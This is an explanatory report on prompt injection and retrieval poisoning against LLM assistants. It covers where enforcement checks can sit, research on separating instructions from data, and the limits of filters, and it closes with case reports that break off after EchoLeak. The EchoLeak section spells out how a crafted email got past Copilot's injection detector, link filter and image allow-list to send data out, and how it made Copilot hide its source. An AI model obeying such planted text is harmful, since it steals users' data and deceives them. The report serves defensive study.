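# Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning: what inline policy enforcement can and cannot stop

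## How untrusted text reaches a model, and where it can be intercepted

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and generates a continuation of it. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator, the organisation that runs the application. In retrieval poisoning, a related attack, the attacker plants documents in a store that the application fetches material from, so that they come up for chosen questions and change the model's answers or actions. Both attacks matter more as assistants move from reading content to taking action, a shift Microsoft (2026) describes in some corporate assistants. For example, an attack on an assistant that can move money can cause a financial loss.

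Inline policy enforcement is a family of defences that place a check in the live path of traffic, where it can allow, change, hold or block a message or an action before it takes effect. The check's position along that path determines what it can read and what it can still prevent.

### How an application builds the model's input

The user's question is usually a small part of what the model receives. The application also includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, notes saved from previous sessions, passages from documents, descriptions of the available tools, and any results those tools have returned. A tool is a function in the application's code, such as one that sends an email. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the application to run that function.

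Programmers who first built applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 combined their instructions with the user's text by joining strings. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) gives the example of a translation service whose prompt is one fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by the user's text.

Chat formats have since added labels. According to OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message contains the operator's instructions and the tool definitions, which are written as type declarations with plain-language comments. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins, where its header ends and where the message stops. A renderer then converts everything, including the labels, into one list of integers, each standing for a token, which is a word or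 a fragment of one. If the model calls a tool, the application runs the function, adds the result as another message and submits the whole list again. A sentence from one tool result is therefore still in the input several steps later.

The roles also form a ranking for conflicts, with system at the top and tool at the bottom. Models learn this ranking in training and follow it imperfectly, and the role itself is just a few more tokens in the same list, so the ranking is not a security boundary. None of the five roles is meant for passages from a document store, so an application has to put them in a message meant for something else. Similarly, the sample code in Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, published for the monitoring company Datadog, sends tool results to the model in a message with the role "user", though inside a block marked as a tool result.

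When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic similarly builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the operator's own prompt. Its pricing reflects this, since Anthropic bills tool names, descriptions, schemas, calls and results as tokens. Much of this text is hidden from users. Willison noted in April 2026 that the system prompts Anthropic publishes omit the tool descriptions the model also receives.

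Everything ends up in one sequence because the model has only one input. It generates an output $y$ one token at a time, each conditioned on the input $x$ and on the tokens so far:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model takes a single input, $x$, with no separate input for text it should only process as data. An operator's rule about bank details and a stranger's sentence about bank details are both part of $x$.

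### Retrieval, step by step

The document passages usually come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a store and gives them to the model to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with Wikipedia as the store. The method has four steps.

The first step is to split documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million passages. Splitting matters for security because it can separate a passage from the date, letterhead or disclaimer on its page.

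Next, an encoder (a smaller neural network) turns each passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. The application stores these vectors in an index. When a question $x$ arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$, and the retriever scores every passage against it:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

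The retriever ranks passages by inner product, largest first, and keeps the top $k$. Lewis and colleagues used $k$ of 5 or 10 in training. The inner product measures how close a passage is to the question. The passage's truth, author and date affect its rank only to the extent that they show in the wording.

The last step is insertion. In the original system, Lewis and colleagues concatenated the question with one passage at a time, then combined the resulting predictions, weighted by retrieval score. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which the application puts all $k$ passages and the question into a single augmented prompt. A malicious passage therefore appears in the same prompt as the legitimate ones.

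Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that one can swap the index and so update what the system knows without retraining. The attacker relies on exactly that property. Arzanipour and colleagues define retrieval poisoning with it: the attacker adds a set of documents $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$ to the store $\mathcal{D}$, leaves retriever and model alone, and succeeds on a target question $q^*$ if

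$$\mathcal{R}(q^*;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}})\cap\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}\neq\varnothing$$

In words, at least one planted document is among the $k$ that the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns. This is a fairly low bar, since an attack counts as successful even if the model then ignores the document. How often the model ignores it probably depends on what other information it has. On one test set, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, by drawing on what the model had learned in training. For a private fact such as a supplier's account number, the model normally has no such knowledge to draw on.

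### Direct and indirect injection

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples of text that made GPT-3 abandon a translation task. He took it from SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command by joining strings and part of an attacker's input runs as a command. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work, and people soon got it to post absurd replies. Goodside's examples and the attacks on the bot are direct injection, in which the hostile text is in the user's own message. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct injection, but TrueFoundry's *Prompt Injection Defense at the Gateway* treats a jailbreak as an attempt to get past the model's safety constraints rather than redirect its task.

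Indirect injection puts the attacker's text in content that the application fetches, such as an email, web page, file or tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and its own test applications. Unlike direct injection, it makes an innocent user the victim, and the attacker needs no account on the application and never interacts with it directly.

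Greshake and colleagues also listed the delivery routes. An attacker can leave text on a public page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. They found that text hidden from visitors to a web page still affected the Bing sidebar when it read that page. An attacker can also hide text in an image, or use a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. If an injection is copied into the assistant's saved notes, it comes back in later sessions.

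An attacker can plant text in something that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. Greshake and colleagues list this as a route of indirect injection, since the user is being tricked. For an enforcement point, though, what matters is where the text appears, and this text appears in the user message, which makes it direct injection.

### A payment to a supplier

Suppose an employee in accounts asks the company's assistant to pay the open invoice from a supplier, Halden Paper, for €18,400. The assistant can search the company's shared drive and create payments through the finance system. The drive holds a genuine letter with the supplier's bank account. Last month, an attacker emailed the company a newer letter giving an account the attacker controls, and a colleague filed it on the drive in good faith.

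Besides the account number, the planted letter might contain instructions telling the assistant to use that account and leave the change out of its summary. The attack would then be both retrieval poisoning and indirect injection.

The letter might instead contain no instructions, only a false statement that Halden Paper has changed banks and has a new account number. A model that followed its operator and user exactly could still pay the thief, because it would be doing what they asked with the facts it had. This is retrieval poisoning without prompt injection. Even a perfect detector, meaning a classifier or model that reads text and decides whether it contains an injection, would find nothing. Checking the letter against a record of the account that the attacker could not alter would expose the false number.

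Arzanipour and colleagues instead classify poisoning by the attacker's goal, which is either to produce false or harmful output or to force in particular content, such as a brand name. An attacker can pursue either goal with instructions or with plain falsehoods, so each of their categories includes both of the types distinguished here.

Weeks before the employee's request, the indexing software split the planted letter into passages and stored their vectors. When the employee types the request, the application searches the drive and retrieves the five closest passages, which include text from the planted letter. The application assembles the prompt and sends it to the model, and the model's response contains a tool call with a payee, an amount and an account number. The finance system accepts the call and sends a payment order to the company's bank. A confirmation returns to the model as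 the tool result, and the employee gets a message that the invoice has been settled.

Each of these stages offers an interception point, a place where a check can stand.

| Interception point | What a check can read | What it can do besides allow | Usual product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document ingestion | The file, its uploader and its origin, but no question yet | Strip hidden text, hold for review, refuse the file | Library in the indexing code |
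| User message | The employee's words and identity | Redact, block | Gateway, library, provider's control |
| Retrieved passages | Each passage with its source, next to the question | Drop or redact single passages | Library; tool-server proxy if search is a tool |
| Assembled prompt | Everything the model is about to read | Mask strings, block the model call | Gateway, library, provider's control |
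| Model response | Generated text and any proposed tool calls | Redact, block, ask for another attempt | Gateway, library, provider's control |
| Tool call | Function name and argument values | Change values, hold for approval, block | Tool-server proxy, library, provider's control |
| Outgoing network request | Destination, and the contents if the check can decrypt them | Hold, block | Network proxy or firewall |
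| Tool result | Data that the function returned | Redact, replace, withhold from the model | Tool-server proxy, library, provider's control |

### What each point reveals about the payment

Nobody is waiting for an answer at ingestion, so a check can be slow. It can also use the letter's provenance, the record of where a piece of text or a value came from, which here shows that the file arrived as an attachment from outside the company. A rule that holds every external document announcing new bank details until someone phones the supplier would catch both versions of the letter. Statistical screening looks less promising for this case. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a filter that removes documents retrieved almost exclusively for a small set of questions, on the theory that planted documents fit this pattern, but a genuine letter about one supplier's bank account fits it too.

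The user message in this example is harmless, so any check on it should let it pass. This is easy to overlook when a product advertises input screening. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for a programming library, describes an input guardrail that checks only the user's prompt, and only on the first model request of a run. Tool arguments and tool results go unchecked unless the developer adds a separate guardrail for them.

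After the search has run, the five passages are still separate objects, each with a known source, so a check can drop one and keep the other four. It can also detect that two letters give different accounts for the same supplier, which would be hard to detect at any earlier point. In many assistants the search is itself a tool, so the passages are a tool result and the two interception points are the same.

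A check on the assembled prompt covers all the text the model will receive, but unless the application labeled the sources in that text, the boundaries between passages are lost, and the check can only mask a string or refuse the whole call. Microsoft advises developers to mark the parts of a prompt because its guardrails perform better when those parts are distinguished. Since the application resubmits the whole sequence after every tool call, the check also screens each tool result before the model receives it. TrueFoundry lists injected tool results among the things its gateway screens prompts for.

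An output check inspects the model's response, including any remark to the employee about a new account, which the letter with instructions is meant to suppress. TrueFoundry does not apply output checks to streamed responses, which reach the user as the model produces them, because there is no complete text to inspect before delivery.

The tool call reduces the request to a payee (Halden Paper), an amount (€18,400) and an account number. A check here is an action control, which examines what the model tries to do rather than how the text reads. It can look up the supplier's account in the company's own register and block a mismatch, whichever version of the letter the attacker planted. The check depends heavily on having something to compare the values with. Pydantic supplies a pattern for international account numbers, meant for redacting personal data, that verifies the country code and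 check digits, but a thief's account has valid check digits too. Microsoft offers a check that flags tool calls that do not fit the user's intent and lets the developer block them or refer them to a person. It may well miss this call, because the employee intended to pay Halden Paper and the call appears to do that.

Holding a tool call for approval works only if the approver sees the information needed to judge it. In Pydantic's library, the run stops, returns the pending call, and resumes once a person has answered. An approver who sees only a payee and an amount will say yes. A warning that the account differs from the one used for the last payment to that supplier might prompt them to phone and check.

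A network check further out can't catch the payment order by its destination, because the order goes to the company's own bank, which any sensible list of permitted addresses includes. The false account is one field in the body of the request. Network checks work much better when the attacker wants data. Greshake and colleagues describe compromised models that use their tools to send information back to the attacker, and in that case the destination reveals the attack without anyone reading the prompt.

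A check on a payment tool's result runs after the payment order has been sent. It can keep content in the result from reaching the model, but it cannot reverse the payment. Pydantic warns that asking the model to retry at this point executes the tool again, which could send the attacker a second payment.

### Who supplies the check

A gateway is a separate server through which a company routes the model traffic of all its applications. TrueFoundry's has four hooks, before and after each model call and before and after each tool call that passes through it. Document passages have no hook of their own, so unless they come from a tool, they reach the gateway already mixed into the prompt. The gateway's administrator also has to decide what happens when the checking service fails. TrueFoundry recommends a production default that lets traffic through, so that an outage at a supplier of checks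 does not stop the application. This is a reasonable commercial choice, but it leaves traffic without that check during the outage. Some vendors offer more than one placement. Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide* lists set-ups for interception at a gateway, through its Multicloud Defense product, and through an inspection interface that a developer's own code can call.

A library runs inside the application and can read anything the application holds, including passages before they are assembled into a prompt and the full conversation at the moment of a tool call. However, every team has to install it and put it in the right places. Examples include Pydantic's library and Datadog's AI Guard, which has hooks before the first model call, before and after a tool runs, and before the final answer. Matsuzaki contrasts this with an agent managed by Amazon's Bedrock service, where the developer's code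 receives only the current tool call's parameters, so a check there cannot judge whether the call fits the user's request. Matsuzaki's employer sells the alternative, so the comparison deserves some caution, but it is worth asking how much of the conversation any managed service lets a check see.

Tool-server proxies exist because many applications now use tools on outside servers instead of containing their own. The applications connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a server describes its tools and accepts calls to them. A proxy between the two can inspect every call and result. TrueFoundry applies permission rules before the tool runs and scans the data afterwards, and Cisco's guide also lists runtime guardrails for MCP. The same connection carries the tool descriptions, which go into the model's input and may have been written by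 an outsider. TrueFoundry advises treating them as untrusted content.

Finally, the company that hosts the model can build the check in. Microsoft's Foundry service has four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. As of June 2026, the two tool points were in preview and worked only for agents (Microsoft's term for assistants that act through tools) built in its own agent service. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection detector, looks for attacks by the user at the input, and for instructions hidden in documents at both the input and the tool response. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so if the agent's guardrail has no controls at the tool points, nothing scans the tool calls or responses.

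Checks also add delay. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, the assistant read one web page's worth of text and made two tool calls, and AI Guard ran six evaluations of roughly 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each, over ten seconds in all. To reduce the delay, TrueFoundry and Pydantic can both run the input check while the model is working and cancel the model call if the check fails. Pydantic holds back all tool calls until the check finishes, because otherwise a payment could go out first.

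### Two basic measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

TrueFoundry puts it as how often, over a collection of attempts, the system takes the attacker's intended action or leaks the targeted data. The formula is trivial, and the difficulty is all in what counts as success. For the supplier payment, the chance of a loss is a product:

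$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{fetched}) \cdot P(\text{proposed} \mid \text{fetched}) \cdot P(\text{executed} \mid \text{proposed})$$

Suppose the retriever returns the planted letter in 90% of trials, the model proposes the false account in half of those, and a check at the tool call lets a fifth of the proposals through. The attack's success rate is then 90% by Arzanipour and colleagues' definition of poisoning, 45% if a tester counts the model's proposals, and 9% if the tester counts payments to the false account.

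The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

The number of false alarms depends on the volume of traffic as well as the false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a company that indexes 20,000 harmless documents a day gets 200 false alarms a day, while it may receive only one planted letter in a year. The share of harmless requests flagged also grows with the number of checks. If a request passes through six checks, each wrong 1% of the time and independently of the others, then $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 5.9%, of harmless requests set off at least one. Real checks probably err on some of the same inputs, which would lower the figure, but employees' ordinary requests can still be stopped much more often than the rate for one check suggests.

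## Why neither a model nor a filter can reliably separate instructions from data

Error rates would matter much less if someone could build a perfect detector, or a model that never treated untrusted text as an instruction. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases, so it is natural to expect a solution for language models too.

### What fixed SQL injection

Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If the finance system joins a fixed piece of SQL to a supplier's name typed in a search box, the database's parser has to use SQL's grammar to tell which parts of the string are commands and which are values. If the typed text contains the right punctuation, the parser ends the value early and treats the rest as a command.

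A parameterised query keeps the two parts separate. The program first sends a template:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The parser turns this into a fixed structure with one empty slot before the database puts the typed text in the slot. The text never goes through the parser, so the database can only compare it with supplier names, whatever it contains, and nobody has to recognise hostile input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds that changes in structure, rather than better recognition of attacks, also fixed other old flaws that confused data with commands.

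Natural language has no grammar that marks commands. "Please pay the new account" is an instruction in an employee's message but information in a supplier's letter. Chat formats use role labels to separate the two, and an application can make the boundary around the letter exact by preventing outside text from producing the reserved tokens. However, a parameterised query also relies on the database engine to handle the query and its parameters differently, whereas a language model handles its whole input in the same way.

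In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. The post describes detectors, special training and the marking of data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. The "may" is appropriate, because an argument about how current models work does not prove that every future design will fail. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and the post warns that companies are now adding language models to their applications in much the same way.

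### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. For example, a backup program is allowed to write to any folder. A user with no access to the payroll folder tells it to save a backup there, and the program overwrites the payroll records. The usual fix is to check the user's rights before the program writes, which works because each request comes from one identifiable user.

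In the supplier payment, the thief who wrote the planted letter has no right to create a payment, so the thief uses the letter to make the assistant create one. Checking the requester's rights doesn't help, because the requester is the employee, who is entitled to pay suppliers. Only the account number came from the thief, and nothing in the model's output reliably shows which passage a value came from. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a manipulated assistant could do.

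The post recommends that a model have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Read strictly, the rule would prevent the assistant from paying any invoice after reading a supplier's letter. That would stop the theft but also remove most of the reason for connecting the assistant to the finance system.

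### How well models separate the two

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is the average difference $\mathcal{D}$ between the model's outputs when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instructions:

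$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\ \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\ g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of tasks, data and probes. A model that concatenated its two arguments would behave the same in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues check the output for a word that indicates the model answered a probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe is a question about the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score counts only cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is how often the model answers the probe when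 it is in the instructions.

They tested nine models on 9,160 such items, using the system prompt for instructions and the user message for data. They then tried to improve the results with carefully worded prompts and, for the seven open models, with further training (fine-tuning). A selection of the results:

| Model | Separation: plain | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
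|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | 96.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

Larger models were no better at separating instructions from data. Gemma-2B's high score may only mean that a small model struggles to do two tasks at once. Fine-tuning made the separation almost complete, but the models then answered far fewer of the probes they were supposed to answer. GPT-4 did well with a good prompt, but it had helped generate the test items, and it still answered hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data.

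The experiment shows that the boundary between instructions and data was a matter of degree in every model tested. Its scores are not attack success rates, since the probes are harmless and nobody adapted them to a defence. The user message is also a poor stand-in for data, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge, because developers train models to do what users ask. The models are several generations old.

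Later methods have improved the trade-off. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents tokens. It rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the model can distinguish data from instructions at its first layer. Separation rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over conventional models with the same training, mostly with little loss of utility. Average attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another, so some injections still worked. ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which tokens are data.

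Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why role labels work so poorly. They trained classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activations, which role label surrounded a piece of neutral text. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style did not match its label, the classifiers mostly identified the role that the style suggested. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when this role confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. If this explanation is right, much of the resistance that models gain from training comes from familiarity with known attacks and may not carry over to text that sounds like an ordinary user.

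### What the theorems about filters rule out

If the model cannot maintain the boundary between instructions and data, a separate filter might. Two lines of theory limit what such a filter can do, though both are easy to overstate.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning. They first show that when text describes a computer program, and the program's behaviour determines whether the text is permissible, no algorithm can decide every case correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. For any program A, one can build a new program that silently runs A and then does something forbidden if and only if A finishes. By judging the new program, a perfect filter would reveal whether A finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

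This proof assumes unlimited memory and program length, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers. They therefore add a second theorem for outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, to its output, and that the filter does not know which transformation was used. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden in encoded form if the recipient can decode it. For any forbidden string and any harmless one, some reversible transformation turns the first into the second, so the harmless string could be an encoding of the forbidden one. A filter that must never let forbidden content through would have to block everything.

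The second theorem matters for stolen data, since a thief who receives the data can decode it. It matters little for the supplier payment, because the finance system uses the account number exactly as written. Even for stolen data, the theorem only rules out perfect detection. A filter that blocked every unreadable string would stop many thefts, but it would also block some legitimate traffic.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows exactly where the first kind of limit applies. If a model can produce every finite string, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide the policy. Otherwise, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, though these may make up a tiny share of real traffic, and the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact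 filter exists in principle, as an impossibly long list. Amer and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to prompt injection. One of their theorems concerns a recipient that carries out every encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, which an assistant that reads documents cannot do.

The other line of theory concerns what a filter can do in limited time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

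The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create and slow to solve, such as computing

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and the attacker's choice of wording encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request. The model extracts the puzzle, spends the time to solve it and acts on the request. The filter runs out of time, and the wording looks like ordinary variation.

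Ball and colleagues construct the model in this proof specifically to extract and solve such puzzles. They call its behaviour contrived, and the theorem does not show that any deployed assistant behaves this way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it does not show how often ordinary attacks get past ordinary filters. The imbalance in ability probably does carry over to deployed systems, where a small, fast detector in front of a large model can miss things that the model would understand.

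Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters applies even to filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that whether an output is harmful depends on something the filter cannot feasibly compute. When harm is easy to determine, they point out, an output filter is trivial to build. Checking the account number in a tool call against the company's supplier register is one of the easy cases.

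### Who was entitled to write it

The supplier payment poses a simpler problem than these theorems and involves no cryptography. The company should follow the instruction "Halden Paper has changed banks, and payments should go to the new account from now on" if Halden Paper's finance department wrote it, but will lose €18,400 by following it if a thief did. The wording may be identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the text has to treat them alike.

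A writer's authority also depends on the subject. Halden Paper may decide where its own money goes, but not what the assistant tells the employee. An instruction to leave the change out of the summary would be suspicious in any supplier's letter, so a detector could reasonably flag it from the text alone.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn the problem of the two identical sentences into a short theorem. Suppose two situations look identical to the assistant after it has made every check available to it, and the payment is right in one and wrong in the other. The assistant must then pay with the same probability $p$ in both. It pays the thief with probability $p$ and refuses the genuine supplier with probability $1-p$, and

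$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. The arithmetic is trivial, and everything depends on the assumption that the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say clearly that the theorem does not prove such pairs exist in every deployment, and that further verification can tell the two situations apart. For Halden Paper, a call to the phone number already on file would do it. Knowing that the letter arrived from outside the company would not, because a genuine letter would too.

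They also tested how detectors and models handle claims of authority, using 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which either claims that the assistant already has permission to reply or merely says that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails deliberately avoided the vocabulary these detectors look for, so the low scores are weaker evidence against detectors than they seem. A detector trained on such pairs might well learn to spot claims of permission, but it would flag true claims along with false ones, and true claims are routine in office email.

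The models did badly for a different reason. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. LLaMA-3.3-70B sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed permission and 49.8% when it did not. SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The system prompt allowed the assistant to act when appropriate, which may not match the situations SecAlign was trained for. Still, training against recognisable injections evidently had not taught the model whose permission counts.

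### Useful without a guarantee

No security product offers a guarantee, but locks and spam filters are still useful. Narisetty and colleagues accept this and treat detectors and model training as worthwhile layers that cannot guarantee protection. A proof by Amer and colleagues also supports the use of filters. It shows that for any fixed pattern of traffic, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted outputs as one likes. The filter only needs to recognise a finite set of permitted outputs that covers nearly all the traffic, and block everything else. The proof does not provide a general method for building such a filter.

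But an attacker does not follow a fixed pattern of traffic. Suppose an attacker is behind a share $\alpha$ of all uses, gets past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time. Amer and colleagues note that the expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

however accurate the filter is on average. Say the company makes 20,000 payments a year, one in a thousand involves a planted letter, and each success costs €18,400. If half of the attacks would succeed without a filter, the company loses €184,000 a year. A filter that reduces this to 5% brings the loss down to €18,400. By this measure the filter is clearly worth having, guarantee or not.

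The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that $\sigma$ stays fixed, because attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against an adaptive attacker in coding environments. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They say the failure probability climbs toward certainty, which is a little too strong. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, about 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and over 99% within a hundred. The lower figure at a hundred suggests that the attack kept failing against some targets. A defence that stops 95% of single attempts may still stop only about a third of attackers who try a hundred times.

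So the reply holds up best when retries are difficult or visible and a single success does limited damage. Repeated attempts leave traces, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. A filter that forces ten attempts instead of one gives the company more chances to notice. That may well be enough for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, but it is a poor basis for letting an assistant make large, irreversible payments.

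For payments, the company can enforce a different rule exactly. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor makes no errors when the forbidden actions form a specified set and the monitor can observe and stop every action. "Never pay an account that is missing from the supplier register" is such a rule. Security engineers call a check that every action must pass through a reference monitor. It enforces only the rule as written, so it will block payments to a genuine supplier's new bank account until someone updates the register. If that person copies the new number from the planted letter, the monitor will approve the payment to the thief.

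## Case reports: how attacks passed the controls of deployed products

Most of the assistants in this section had detectors, output filters or network restrictions, but attackers got around them. Nearly all of these attackers were researchers, who usually told the vendor first and published once there was a fix.

### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and giving the model what it finds. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them, so it also searches text from strangers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, used this in an attack called EchoLeak.

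The attacker could send the email from any address. It contained only text, with no malware attached, so Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak*, a later case study, that a company's usual mail security would let it through. The employee didn't have to open it.

The attack required Copilot to retrieve the email, and a short email on one subject would come up only for questions about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long one, with sections presented as guides to different personnel matters, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each. If Copilot splits emails into chunks and compares vectors, each section would be close to a different group of questions. Ravia had to assume that it does, because Microsoft has not published how Copilot's retrieval works. In the researchers' tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. This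 is retrieval poisoning as well as indirect injection, and the attacker needed no access to the company's files because Copilot also searches the user's mailbox, and anyone can send email to it.

The attack then had to pass four protections:

- Microsoft runs a detector for what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks, meaning indirect injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the detector let it through.
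- The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it had into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only some of the ways to write one.
- An employee would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which a browser loads by itself. Microsoft had restricted images to a list of approved domains, a browser rule known as a content security policy. One of the approved domains belonged to a Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.
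- Copilot normally mentions the sources it has used. The email asked its "recipient" not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack. The employee still has to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, but that is ordinary use of the product. The attack used the employee's permission to read company data, as in the confused deputy problem. It could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

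Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The public entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 beside a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft assumed that the damage reaches beyond Copilot itself, which seems right for an attack that takes files and emails belonging to other services.

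Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it made that entry only three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

### Copilot again, a year later

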